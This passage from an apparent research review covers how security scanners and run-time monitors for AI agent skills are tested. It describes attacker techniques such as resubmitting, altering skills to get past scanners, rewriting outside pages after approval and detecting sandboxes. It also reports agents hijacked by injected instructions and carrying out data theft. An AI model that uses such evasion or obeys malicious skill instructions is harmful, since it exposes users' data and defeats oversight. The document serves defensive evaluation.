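To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-admission rate in one domain is below 5%, a company needs the scanner to catch at least 59 attacks without a miss. A scanner that misses 5% of attacks would do this only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Testing all 15 domains in SkillSec-Eval this way would require 885 attacks (15 × 59), plus 885 benign twins.

Spreading 59 attacks across all 15 domains would take much less work, but the results would be almost useless for judging a scanner in any one domain. Each domain would have about four attacks, and a scanner that catches all four could still miss up to 53% of attacks in that domain.

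The 885 is a minimum, and a very good scanner would probably fail the test. One with a true false-admission rate of 1% in every domain would be expected to miss about nine of the 885 attacks, and a single miss is enough to fail. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer, but only with a larger sample:

| Misses allowed per domain | Attacks per domain | Attacks in 15 domains | Chance that a scanner with a 1% rate passes in all 15 |
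|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 885 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,395 | 2% |
| 4 | 181 | 2,715 | 57% |

The sample size needed also depends on how the company will use the results. If it will buy the scanner only when every domain passes, 59 attacks per domain are enough, because a domain with an error rate of 5% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. But if the company approves the scanner separately for each domain that passes, and the true error rate is 5% everywhere, 59 attacks per domain would leave a 53% chance of at least one mistaken approval. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 112 attacks per domain, or 1,680 in total, with no errors by the scanner.

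A scanner's high miss rate in its worst domain may also be due to chance. If its true miss rate were 5% in all 15 domains, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one domain had six or more misses out of 59, an observed rate of over 10%. The company should retest the worst domain with new skills before concluding that the scanner is weak there.

With only 59 benign twins, the estimate of the false-rejection rate is fairly rough. If a scanner flagged 12 of them, the 95% interval would run from 12% to 32%. A company that cares about the difference between those rates would need more benign skills, which are easier to find than attacks.

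All of these numbers are valid only if the attacks within each domain are independent, which near-copies of one attack are not. Reusing the same 59 attacks in every domain is reasonable and makes the domains easier to compare, but the test would then cover 59 distinct attacks rather than 885.

### How close published benchmarks come

None of the benchmarks discussed here reports a scanner's false-admission and false-rejection rates by business domain. SkillSec-Eval has the most suitable range of domains, but it gives only overall rates. RuntimeTickets has well-matched twins, but its 60 pairs would barely be enough for one domain.

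*SkillAudit* (2026) reports results for 23 occupation categories, but only for how much skills help agents complete tasks. It tested its security scanner on 29 skills with 186 planted problems and reports those results by severity. The scanner found 97.0% of the high-severity problems and 90.9% of all problems. With only about one skill per occupation category, a breakdown by occupation would have meant little.

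Testing on two benchmarks is a partial substitute. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) compares five scanners on a 556-case subset of SkillTrustBench and on 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench. However, the two benchmarks are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues found that 14.6% of the malicious records in MalSkillBench had the same text as a malicious skill in SkillTrustBench.

LatentTriad comes closest in size and in how it splits the data. Divided evenly among 15 domains, its 2,915 pairs would give about 194 per domain, more than the 181 needed to allow four misses. Its 1,954 groups of related skills would give about 130 per domain, more than twice the minimum of 59. The pairs come from five existing collections and probably aren't spread evenly across business domains, but labelling them by domain would show which domains lack examples and would take far less work than building a new benchmark.

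## Measuring detection when attackers adapt

ClawHub publishes scan results alongside each skill, so an attacker can read the verdict on an upload, edit the skill and try again. The malicious skills in a benchmark are fixed, so a recall of 95% measures how well a scanner catches those attacks as written. It is much weaker evidence of how well the scanner would catch skills that an attacker has revised after seeing its verdict.

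NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an idea of how much a score can change once attackers adapt. NIST staff tested an agent, running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that read emails and files containing hidden malicious instructions. The best existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. The model is old and an agent is not a scanner, so neither figure predicts a scanner's error rate. But the agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% rate was due more to weak attacks than to a strong agent. Studies of attacks on language models have found the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most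 resistant model stopped 87% of attacks when attackers had 150 queries, but only 66% when they had the most queries tested.

Fixed collections are still useful for comparing scanners and for regression testing. In an adaptive test, each scanner faces different attacks, and its score depends partly on how skilled and persistent the attackers were, so scores are hard to compare. Testers can add the attacks that succeed in an adaptive test to the fixed collection. Fixed collections are also useful because many real attackers make little effort to adapt, as the near-identical ClawHavoc skills suggest. A scanner that does badly on a fixed collection is probably not worth testing further, but one that does well still needs an adaptive test.

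### What retries do to an error rate

Suppose a malicious skill has a chance p of getting past the scanner on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it gets in at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Badhe and colleagues' combined checks had a false-admission rate of 7.9%. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has a 56% chance of at least one admission (1 − 0.921¹⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, a scanner would need a false-admission rate of about 0.5% per try. To support a claim of that rate, testers would have to see the scanner catch almost 600 independent attacks without a miss.

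Independence is a strong assumption, though. A scanner that uses only pattern rules gives an unchanged skill the same verdict every time, so resubmitting it achieves nothing. Some attacks may also be much easier to catch than others. Suppose one attack in ten has a 79% chance of passing on each try and the rest never pass. The average on the first try is again 7.9%, but retries then make little difference:

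| Tries | Every attack has a 7.9% chance each time | One attack in ten has a 79% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 56.1% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 80.7% | 10.0% |

NIST's result fell between these extremes. Its testers repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, virtually every attack would have succeeded at least once. Success rates varied widely between the five goals, which probably explains why the average wasn't higher.

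The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each rejection may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. A single-try error rate doesn't measure how fast attackers learn.

Scanners that use language models can change their verdict on the same skill from one run to the next. In Yang, Ying and colleagues' repeat runs on MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of skills, even more than SkillSpector did. If a scanner rejects a malicious skill two times in three, an attacker who submits it three times unchanged has a 70% chance of getting it admitted. A library can prevent this by storing its verdict on each skill and reusing it for exact copies.

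### A test that gets stricter with each resubmission

Some statistical tests can limit the damage from retries. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) applies one to a registry that wants to admit only useful skills. An agent attempts a series of hidden tasks, each with and without the skill. A running score starts at 1, rises when the skill helps and falls when it hurts. The registry admits the skill once the score reaches 1/a, where a is the error rate it will tolerate. For a 5% error rate the target is 20, and a useless skill has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it, however often the registry checks the score and whenever it decides to stop. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

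That guarantee covers one submission. In simulations, a useless skill passed within five submissions 12.7% of the time and within 20 submissions 42.4% of the time. Chettupalli and Dingari therefore divide the 5% among all of a skill author's attempts. The allowed error rate is 2.2% for the first attempt, 0.7% for the second and 0.4% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts follow. With this rule, the chance of passing within 20 submissions fell to 2.4%. The 5% limit holds even if the attempts aren't independent and the skill author learns from every rejection, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

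This protection makes testing longer for honest authors. In the simulations, a typical helpful skill needed about 49 hidden tasks without the rule. With the rule, it needed about 14 more on a first attempt, and a tenth attempt needed 61 more than the first.

A security gate can't copy this method directly. The usefulness test has a known maximum error rate because a useless skill gains nothing, on average, on new hidden tasks. There is no comparable limit on how often a scanner admits malicious skills. Under the same schedule, the scanner's false-admission rate on a tenth attempt would have to be below about 0.055%, and to confirm that, it would have to catch roughly 5,500 attacks without a miss.

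The general approach is still useful. A library can count each skill author's attempts and send later ones to a stricter check, such as a human reviewer. It can also choose its sandbox tasks only after the skill is submitted. Chettupalli and Dingari do this by recording a fingerprint of the skill before generating the hidden tasks. Their scheme also counts abandoned tests, so an author can't reset the count by quitting a test.

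Counting attempts works only if the registry can identify submitters. An attacker with several accounts gets several error budgets, and Chettupalli and Dingari leave that problem to identity checks or deposits. A company library has an advantage here because the company already knows who writes its skills. The method also can't replace a security scan. When Chettupalli and Dingari ran a scan on 87 benchmark skills, the risks it found were unrelated to how much the skills helped.

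### What an adaptive test should specify

The result of an adaptive test is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lists what its attackers know, what they may change and what feedback they receive. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence, while its adaptive attacker receives feedback such as the defence's explanations. Neither may change the defence or the user's task. Evaluators of a skill scanner should state whether attackers see only a verdict, see the reasons for it, or can read the scanner's code. They should also state whether attackers may change a skill after approval or spread the harm across several skills.

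A test needs separate limits for scanner queries and resubmissions. A library can count the skills submitted to it, but anyone can run a private copy of an open-source scanner as often as they like. Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard are all open source, so attackers could practice against them even if a library limited submissions. A test that allowed ten submissions and no private queries would probably underestimate the risk.

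The tester should also record whether the attacker or the vendor made the last change. If a vendor updates its scanner after seeing the attacks, a retest on those attacks is only a regression test. To find out whether the update helps against adaptive attackers, the tester has to let them respond to the new version. Reporting each round separately, with the scanner's version, makes the order of changes clear.

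Testers must then run every altered skill in a sandbox to check that it still causes harm, since an edit may get a skill past the scanner by breaking the attack. They should also report how many fail this check, because an attacker who has to break most attacks to get them admitted is less of a threat.

Benign skills need the same alterations as malicious ones. Otherwise, a scanner that flagged every altered skill would appear to have perfect recall and no extra false alarms. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing controls on agents' actions. The protocol would also measure how much useful work still gets done, how often the defence asks a person for approval and how much overhead the monitoring adds.

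A graph of the main result can plot the share of attacks admitted at least once against the number of tries. If the curve levels off early, some attacks never get through, and if it keeps climbing, further tries get more attacks admitted. A second line can show the share of altered benign skills that the scanner rejects. The sample size is the number of distinct attacks, so 60 attacks with ten tries each give a sample of 60, even though they produce up to 600 verdicts. If 18 of the 60 have been admitted by the tenth try, the 95% interval for the share admitted is 20% to 43%.

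A high success rate on such a graph applies only to the scanner that supplied the feedback. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that this rate is not evidence that the same attacks would get past other scanners or are common.

### SkillSentry and its four runs

A scanner that judges a skill by what it does should be less affected by changes to the skill's files. SkillSentry, which Li and colleagues released in August 2026, works this way. It infers from the description what the skill needs for its advertised job, searches the files for behaviour that might exceed those needs, and designs a test for each instance it finds.

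Each test runs the same task four times, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one containing a decoy, such as a fake password file that the task doesn't require. SkillSentry ignores anything that also happens without the skill, since the agent or the task must have caused it. It reports a violation only if the remaining effect was completed, can be traced to the skill's files and goes beyond the advertised job. One skill, for example, was advertised as asking before it deleted temporary files, but decoy files disappeared without any request for confirmation when the skill was on and stayed when it was off.

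On the unaltered skills in MalSkillBench, SkillSentry caught 94.7% of malicious skills and flagged 2.3% of benign ones. Li and colleagues then tested it on four sets of skills altered to get past scanners. Each cell below gives the share of malicious skills caught, then the share of benign skills flagged.

| Scanner | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 98% / 7% | 100% / 18% | 100% / 8% | 76% / 0% |
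| Cisco, with language model | 70% / 8% | 76% / 20% | 98% / 20% | 28% / 28% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 0% / 27% | 24% / 26% | 0% / 26% | 100% / 80% |
| SkillSpector, with language model | 33% / 34% | 49% / 33% | 25% / 35% | 100% / 93% |
| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | 3% / 14% | 22% / 31% | 0% / 32% | 0% / 0% |

Skill Vetter caught 98.7% of malicious skills in MalSkillBench, more than SkillSentry did, but at most 22% in any altered set. On set D, four of the seven rival configurations flagged no skills. SkillSpector caught every malicious skill in that set, but it also flagged 80% of benign ones when using only rules and 93% when using a language model. Cisco's scanner flagged malicious and benign skills equally often, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart.

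Most of this does not show up in F1 scores. SkillSpector's rules had the highest F1 of the seven rival tools on set D, at 0.71, but flagging every skill would have scored 0.67.

SkillSentry was clearly the best of these scanners on altered skills, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The published rates imply that set D has only about 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, so SkillSentry's recall there could be from 63% to 86%, and its false-rejection rate could be as high as 6%. The table also has no results for the same malicious skills before alteration, so some of the rivals' poor recall may come from a different mix of attacks rather than the alterations.

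The test also may not measure how often the scanners would flag benign skills that happen to look like the altered ones. Five of the seven rivals had exactly the same false-alarm rate on sets B and C, although the two sets use different alterations. The most likely explanation is that both sets contain the same unaltered benign skills.

SkillSentry is also slow. On a sample from SkillTrustBench, it took about two minutes and read roughly 190,000 tokens per skill, while Cisco's scanner with a language model took 51 seconds. It can also return "unresolved" when it fails to trigger the behaviour it is testing for, and a company would have to decide whether to admit those skills.

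### SkillDetonate on altered and wild skills

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, altered the benign skills as well. Their tool, SkillDetonate, has an agent run each skill in a sandbox and records file, process and network activity. If the skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as a stored login key, the sandbox returns a harmless marker instead of the contents and tracks where the marker goes. SkillDetonate flags a skill that sends marked data to an unapproved destination, writes outside approved folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. The agent's own assessment of the skill doesn't affect the result.

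The main test used 150 malicious and 50 benign skills, each in its original form and two altered forms:

| | Original | First alteration | Second alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught by SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Malicious skills caught by Cisco | 64.0% | 5.3% | 24.0% |
| Benign skills flagged by SkillDetonate | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Benign skills flagged by Cisco | 2% | 2% | 30% |

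SkillDetonate averages 97% detection at a 2% false-positive rate, the paper's headline result. The 150 verdicts on benign skills cover three forms of the same 50 skills, so the false-positive rate is less certain than it would be with 150 different skills. One false alarm among 50 skills gives an interval of 0.4% to 10.5% for that rate.

After the second alteration, Cisco's scanner flagged 30% of benign skills and only 24% of malicious ones, so it was evidently reacting to the alteration rather than to the harm. Testers who altered only the malicious skills would have measured 24% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate on the unaltered benign ones, and might have concluded that the scanner still detected some of the attacks.

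SkillDetonate keeps its false-positive rate low by tracking the marked data. When Ji and colleagues switched the tracking off, detection barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16% because many benign skills also read sensitive files or use the network.

The team also ran SkillDetonate on 622 of the 703 wild skills in MalSkillBench. It caught 87.6% of them in their original form and 83.8% and 90.5% after the two alterations, an average of 87.3% across the three versions. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the originals but only about 10% of the altered versions. It would therefore have caught more malicious skills than SkillDetonate for a company that faced only unaltered attacks. This test included no benign skills, so it couldn't measure false-alarm rates.

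The other 81 wild skills are missing because the team could not reproduce their harmful behaviour in its sandbox. If a company admitted skills that it couldn't test, recall on the 703 originals would be 77.5%. In most of the misses among the 622, the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no harmful behaviour to observe. A different agent might have followed it, so a company should run the sandbox test with the agent its employees use and repeat it after changing models.

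### Neither tool has faced attackers of its own

Neither study tested its tool against attackers who were trying to beat it. Sets B and C in SkillSentry's test use the two alterations that Ji and colleagues designed, and the other two sets also draw on earlier work. Ji and colleagues developed their alterations against existing scanners, one of them against Cisco's. SkillDetonate also caught 89.3% of skills altered by an unrelated method, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on the team's own alterations. But that method wasn't designed to beat SkillDetonate either.

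The results are more comparable to NIST's 11% than to its 81%, because they were measured before attackers had a chance to respond. Judging a skill by its behaviour probably makes an attacker's job harder, since a malicious skill has to do its harm eventually. But Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a skill may behave differently when it detects a sandbox, and that no sandbox test can rule this out.

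Results for altered skills can also vary between studies. Set D imitates the unrelated method that Ji and colleagues used. In their test, Cisco's scanner caught 84.7% of the altered skills, compared with 64% before alteration. In Li and colleagues' test, the same company's scanner caught between 0% and 28%, depending on its configuration. The two teams started from different skills and may have applied the method differently. An altered collection is still fixed, and its scores may not carry over to other skills.

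### Public and private test sets

A private test set like skillscan.sh's is harder for vendors to tune to and doesn't give attackers working examples. Setting aside part of a public collection for testing is a weaker precaution. After Yang, Ying and colleagues rewrote Skill Vetter's prompts, they tested the new version on unused skills from two benchmarks they had already studied and on SkillSafetyBench, which they had not studied. With Qwen3.6, F1 rose slightly on both familiar benchmarks, to 0.91 and 0.97. On SkillSafetyBench it fell from 0.45 to 0.40, and the new version missed 74% of malicious skills. The fall is small enough that it could be due to chance, but a buyer who saw only the familiar benchmarks would not have known that the tool could score so low. The rewrite did improve results on SkillSafetyBench with the other two models. With GPT-5.4, the share of malicious skills missed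 fell from 34% to 21%.

A private test set loses some of its value each time someone uses it. A vendor that can submit a new version every day and see the score can keep the changes that raise the score and discard the rest, and so tune its scanner to skills it has never seen. Machine-learning competitions have had the same problem, and Chettupalli and Dingari cite two remedies, the reusable holdout and the Ladder leaderboard, which limit what each score reveals by adding noise or reporting it less precisely. A scoreboard for scanners could do the same, or limit how often each vendor may submit.

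To let outsiders check a private set's labels, the tester can publish a fingerprint of the set before testing and release the skills afterwards. Outsiders can then confirm that the tester didn't swap any skills, and can dispute the labels. The released set can be used for regression tests while the tester builds a new one for the next round. This takes more work than reusing one collection. Releasing attacks that still get past current scanners would also be irresponsible, so the tester may have to hold those back until vendors have fixed the problem.

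A private test set doesn't replace an adaptive test, because its skills, like those in a public set, aren't revised in response to the scanner. A company with a limited budget could run an adaptive test on just the scanner it intends to buy.

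## Whether admission tests predict unauthorised tool calls

An admission test checks whether the scanner admits a skill, but the company cares about what its agents do with the skills it admits. An agent may never act on a malicious skill that the scanner let in, and it may do harm with a skill that the scanner was right to admit. Few researchers have tested both admission and agent behaviour on the same skills, and the measures they use are easy to confuse.

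### What to count at run time

An unauthorised tool call is an agent's attempt to use a tool, destination or permission that the skill or the operator's policy doesn't allow. Testers can count individual calls, runs (an agent's work on one task from start to finish) or skills, and the choice can reverse the impression a result gives.

The invented log below covers ten runs of an agent with the same malicious skill installed. In seven of them, the skill's script tries 100 times to send out a customer file, and the monitor stops 99 of the calls. In the other three, the agent never starts the script.

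| Runs | Unauthorised calls | Blocked | Legitimate calls | Wrongly blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 400 | 396 | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 to 7 | 300 | 297 | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| All ten | 700 | 693 | 200 | 4 | 6 |

| Measure | Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | unauthorised calls | 693 / 700 | 99% |
| False-block rate | legitimate calls | 4 / 200 | 2% |
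| Attempt rate | runs | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Harm rate | runs | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Harm rate after an attempt | runs with an attempt | 7 / 7 | 100% |
| Completion rate | runs | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Completion without harm | runs | 2 / 10 | 20% |

The monitor blocks 99% of unauthorised calls, yet the script succeeds every time it tries to send the customer file outside the company. The percentage of calls wrongly blocked also understates the disruption, because one blocked call can make a whole task fail. Here, the monitor wrongly blocks four calls out of 200, and four out of ten tasks fail as a result.

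The harm rate counts every call that got through as harmful. Such a call might still fail because the receiving server is down, so testers should check what arrived at the destination. All 700 unauthorised calls came from one malicious skill, so the log is a sample of only one attack.

### From admission to harm

The chance that a malicious skill does harm in a given task is the product of four rates, one for each stage it has to get through:

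P(harm) = P(admitted) × P(selected | admitted) × P(attempted | selected) × P(not blocked | attempted)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier ones. The third factor, for example, is the chance of an attempt among skills that the scanner admitted and the agent then selected. A test on all malicious skills doesn't measure this chance, because it includes skills the scanner would have rejected.

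Suppose a test set has 90 crude attacks and ten subtle ones. The scanner rejects all the crude attacks and admits all the subtle ones, so its false-admission rate is 10%. In a separate test without the scanner, an agent attempts the unauthorised calls in nine of the crude attacks and nine of the subtle ones, or 18% of the total. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 1.8% of the attacks would lead to an unauthorised call. The true figure is 9% if the agent always selects the skill and there is no monitor, because the agent attempts the calls in nine of the ten attacks that the scanner admits. Multiplying the rates can also overestimate the risk, if agents tend to ignore the attacks that scanners miss.

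Testers can measure how often admitted skills make unauthorised tool calls by recording the scanner's verdict on every skill, running them all anyway, and examining the runs of those it would have admitted. SkillSec-Eval can't provide this figure because it used different attacks at each stage.

### RuntimeTickets: scanners and run-time defences

*RuntimeTickets*, released in November 2026, comes closer because it draws both its admission test and its run-time test from the same 60 pairs of malicious and benign skills. It scores every defence on an overlook rate and an overkill rate. For a scanner, these are the false-admission and false-rejection rates. For a run-time defence, the overlook rate is the share of attack runs in which a harmful transmission gets through, and the overkill rate is the share of benign runs in which the defence blocks the task's legitimate delivery.

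The study also introduces a defence called *RuntimeTickets*. If a malicious skill emails a report to the person named in the task and also sends that person a file of passwords, a list of approved addresses would allow both messages. Under *RuntimeTickets*, a language model reads the task and the skill beforehand and proposes a "ticket", which can narrow what the operator already allows but never widen it. Every transmission must go to the task's recipient, contain the kind of object the task calls for, and stay within the number of transmissions the task needs. An ordinary program, with no language model, checks these conditions at the network connection, so it also catches transmissions by a skill's scripts.

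The run-time tests used two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, each with two models.

| Defence | Overlook rate | Overlook rate, attempted attacks only | Overkill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 66.7% | | 18.3% |
| Cisco's scanner, with language model | 18.3% | | 20.0% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 46.7% | | 45.0% |
| SkillSpector, with language model | 1.7% | | 53.3% |
| No run-time defence | 27.5% | 100% | 0% |
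| Fixed list of approved destinations | 15.8% | 75.0% | 5.7% |
| *RuntimeTickets* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cisco's scanner admitted 11 malicious skills with a language model and 40 without one, and using the model led it to reject one more benign skill. SkillSpector admitted one malicious skill but rejected 32 of the 60 benign ones, 27 of them because of its rules alone. SkillSpector's model can normally discard findings from the rules, but in this test a skill that failed the rules never reached the model, so the scanner might reject fewer benign skills in ordinary use.

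The overlook rates for scanners and run-time defences aren't comparable. Every malicious skill that a scanner admits counts as overlooked, but with a run-time defence, a skill can count as overlooked only if an agent attempts the attack. Agents often didn't attempt it, even though the researchers had kept only pairs whose attack an agent had attempted at least once in two unprotected trial runs. Having no run-time defence therefore gives an overlook rate of 27.5%, lower than the 66.7% for Cisco's rules.

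The two experiments also barely overlap. The run-time test covered only harm caused by sending something out, nearly all of it data theft. Cisco's scanner with a language model admitted none of the 36 data-theft skills. Its 11 misses were other attacks, such as destroying files or switching off safety checks, and at most one of them could have been in the run-time test. SkillSpector's single miss wasn't in it. Cisco's 18.3% miss rate therefore can't be multiplied by the 27.5% attempt rate to get a harm rate of 5%, since the two rates describe different sets of attacks. So even this study can't show how often the skills that scanners miss cause harm.

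The perfect score for *RuntimeTickets* is based on few cases. The published percentages and significance tests imply that only 11 of the 60 pairs qualified for the run-time test, and that agents attempted the attack in seven or eight of the 38 or so attack runs under this defence. A defence that let through about a third of attempted attacks could plausibly have stopped all seven or eight. Harmful transmissions got out in ten of the 11 pairs with no defence, five with the list of approved destinations and none with tickets. If tickets were no better than the list, a difference at least this large between them would arise by chance about one time in 16.

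There were also no wrongful blocks in 38 benign runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 9.2%. Agents completed the delivery in 68.4% of benign runs with the defence on and 66.7% without it, so the failures probably had other causes. The defence could inspect the legitimate deliveries because they were unencrypted. It holds back any transmission it can't read, so a company whose agents send encrypted data would have to give it a way to see the contents. Someone would also have to specify, for each task, who should receive what.

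The number of blocked calls is a poor measure of the number of attacks. In the same log, the program refused 1,473 requests across the benign and malicious runs, although only a handful of runs contained an attempted attack. Agents repeat failed requests and also make routine ones, such as downloading a software package, that the operator hasn't approved.

In a smaller test on Claude Code, the researchers compared these defences with SkillGuard, which assesses each tool call by the kind of power it uses. SkillGuard let harmful transmissions through in two of nine attack runs because it treated them as ordinary shell commands. It ran in a mode that automatically approves actions it would normally refer to a person, so in normal use a careful user might have stopped some of these transmissions.

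### SkillLifeBench: which code ran

A scanner's verdict applies to particular files, so it can predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent runs those files. SkillLifeBench, released in October 2026, checks this by linking each tool call to the code that carried it out. Zhang and colleagues built 388 pairs of cases for the benchmark. Both cases in a pair have the same request and permissions, but in one, something about the skill has changed, such as its code, description or version, or the response it gets from a tool.

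For 60 tasks in which agents had to choose and manage skills, the team ran 14 models on the changed version of each, 840 runs in all:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 548 | 103 |
| Task not completed | 153 | 36 |

About one completed task in six (103 runs) also achieved the attacker's goal, and a user who checked only the finished work would have seen nothing wrong. Counting only harm can also mislead, since GPT-6 Luna caused none but completed just 19 of its 60 tasks. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, completed 52 and did harm in 19 of those. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank models by the share of tasks completed without harm.

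In 78 of the 139 harmful runs, the harm first occurred after the agent had run different code from the version it had selected. One case uses a real OpenClaw update that stopped a file-packaging skill from including hidden version-control data. In the test, the library listed the fixed version as active and returned it when queried, but a saved reference still pointed to the old code. The agent produced a package containing the right document and the forbidden data. In 36 runs made just after updates like this one, the records always listed the new version, but 12 runs used the old one and six of those caused harm.

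A company can catch this by comparing a fingerprint of the code that ran with that of the approved version. Checking the files on disk isn't enough, because the old code may still be in memory. In a test of recovery after an incident, a simple rule that checked fingerprints and saved references led to a useful, harmless result on the next task in 100 of 154 cases. A language model with the same evidence led to one in 101 cases, and a language model with only ordinary logs and version records led to one in 76.

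These results show that such mismatches can defeat a correct approval, but not how common they are, because the researchers created them deliberately. The 60 tasks are five variations on each of 12 templates. Agents completed between 20 and 62 of 70 runs without harm, depending on the template, so 12 different templates could give quite different averages. The recovery test used only two small models. SkillLifeBench includes no scanner, so it can't show whether a better admission score leads to fewer harmful calls.

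### ToolGuardian: two stages tested separately

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests admission and run-time control in one system. It covers tools that agents call through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol, rather than skills with a SKILL.md file. The test set contains eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of open-source tools, with the descriptions left unchanged. The system collects evidence from a tool's description, then its system calls, then a trial run with simulated services, and finally its source code. It then applies logical rules to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely.

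| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Benign tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 |
| Plus trial run | 6 | 0 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 |

Reading the source code caught one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two benign ones, since powerful code looks risky whatever its purpose. The best result, from a trial run without source code, was a false-admission rate of two in eight, with an interval of 7% to 59%. At that stage the rules also restricted all eight benign tools, so a company that treated "restricted" as a rejection would have a false-rejection rate of 100%.

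The run-time test had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and eight with several steps. The logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model each classified all 20 correctly. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that the scenarios were "co-designed with the policy rules", so the perfect score mainly shows that the software applies its rules as intended. In a more informative experiment, they removed the scoring program's rules about combinations of actions. The program still classified all 12 single actions correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer workflows.

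The admission and run-time stages were tested independently, and tools rejected at admission stayed in the run-time scenarios. The results therefore can't show whether the malicious tools that got past admission were also the ones most likely to get past the run-time stage.

### Content that changes after approval

A correct verdict can go out of date even if nobody updates the skill, as the security firm AIR demonstrated in June 2026. AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build web pages with a Google design tool. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill had no malicious code of its own but sent agents to an outside web page, which AIR rewrote after the scans. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, had marked the skill safe. The payload was harmless and collected only the user's email address, according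 to The Hacker News (2026).

AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The firm sells a firewall that evaluates skills, so it benefits if buyers lose faith in scanners (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) provides some evidence beyond AIR's account by following the traces that the skill left on GitHub, including the proposal to add it to a collection and the review it received. The demonstration shows that the gap exists, whatever the skill's true reach was.

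The skill's author need not be involved. Manifold Security found that 349 skills cited placeholder domains, the kind authors use in examples, and that these domains were redirecting some visitors to scams (Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*). In both cases, a checksum of the skill's files would still match the approved version, because only the outside page had changed.

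Attackers can also change the skill itself. In August 2026, Zenity Labs reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Some of those downloads may date from before the malicious code was added, and others may never have led to an agent running it. Pinning each skill to an approved version would protect a company against this kind of change, though not against AIR's.

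### Skills that are harmful only together

An agent can use all its installed skills in one session. If one skill reads local files and another posts messages to the internet, the agent has a way to leak data, even if each skill is harmless alone. ToolGuardian gives the example of two benign tools, one that queries a database and one that updates projects on GitHub. The system admits both tools but blocks a workflow that would carry database records into a GitHub update.

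*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often two skills that pass a check separately would fail it together. The researchers searched 1,520 ClawHub skills for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials and contacting outside servers, and listed ten combinations that a cautious operator might forbid. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs (22%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

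Most of these were false alarms, often because the search had wrongly identified what a skill could do. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, checked 200 of the matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang, Qian and colleagues estimate that 18% of matches were real risks, with an interval of 11% to 27%. They estimate that about 4% of all pairs carry a real risk, assuming that a pair's matches tend to be right or wrong together. A company with 20 skills has 190 pairs, so at that rate it would have about eight risky ones if its skills resembled a random draw from the 651.

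A risky pair of skills does harm only if an agent uses it. The researchers directly asked models with a risky pair installed to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence of commands in all nine trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused once. In a further test, six models from other companies agreed to the request in 11 of 18 trials with the risky pair installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills. The risky pair therefore didn't make the models more willing, and the choice of model mattered far more. Because the user openly requested the actions, these tests don't show how often a risky pair would lead to harm during ordinary work.

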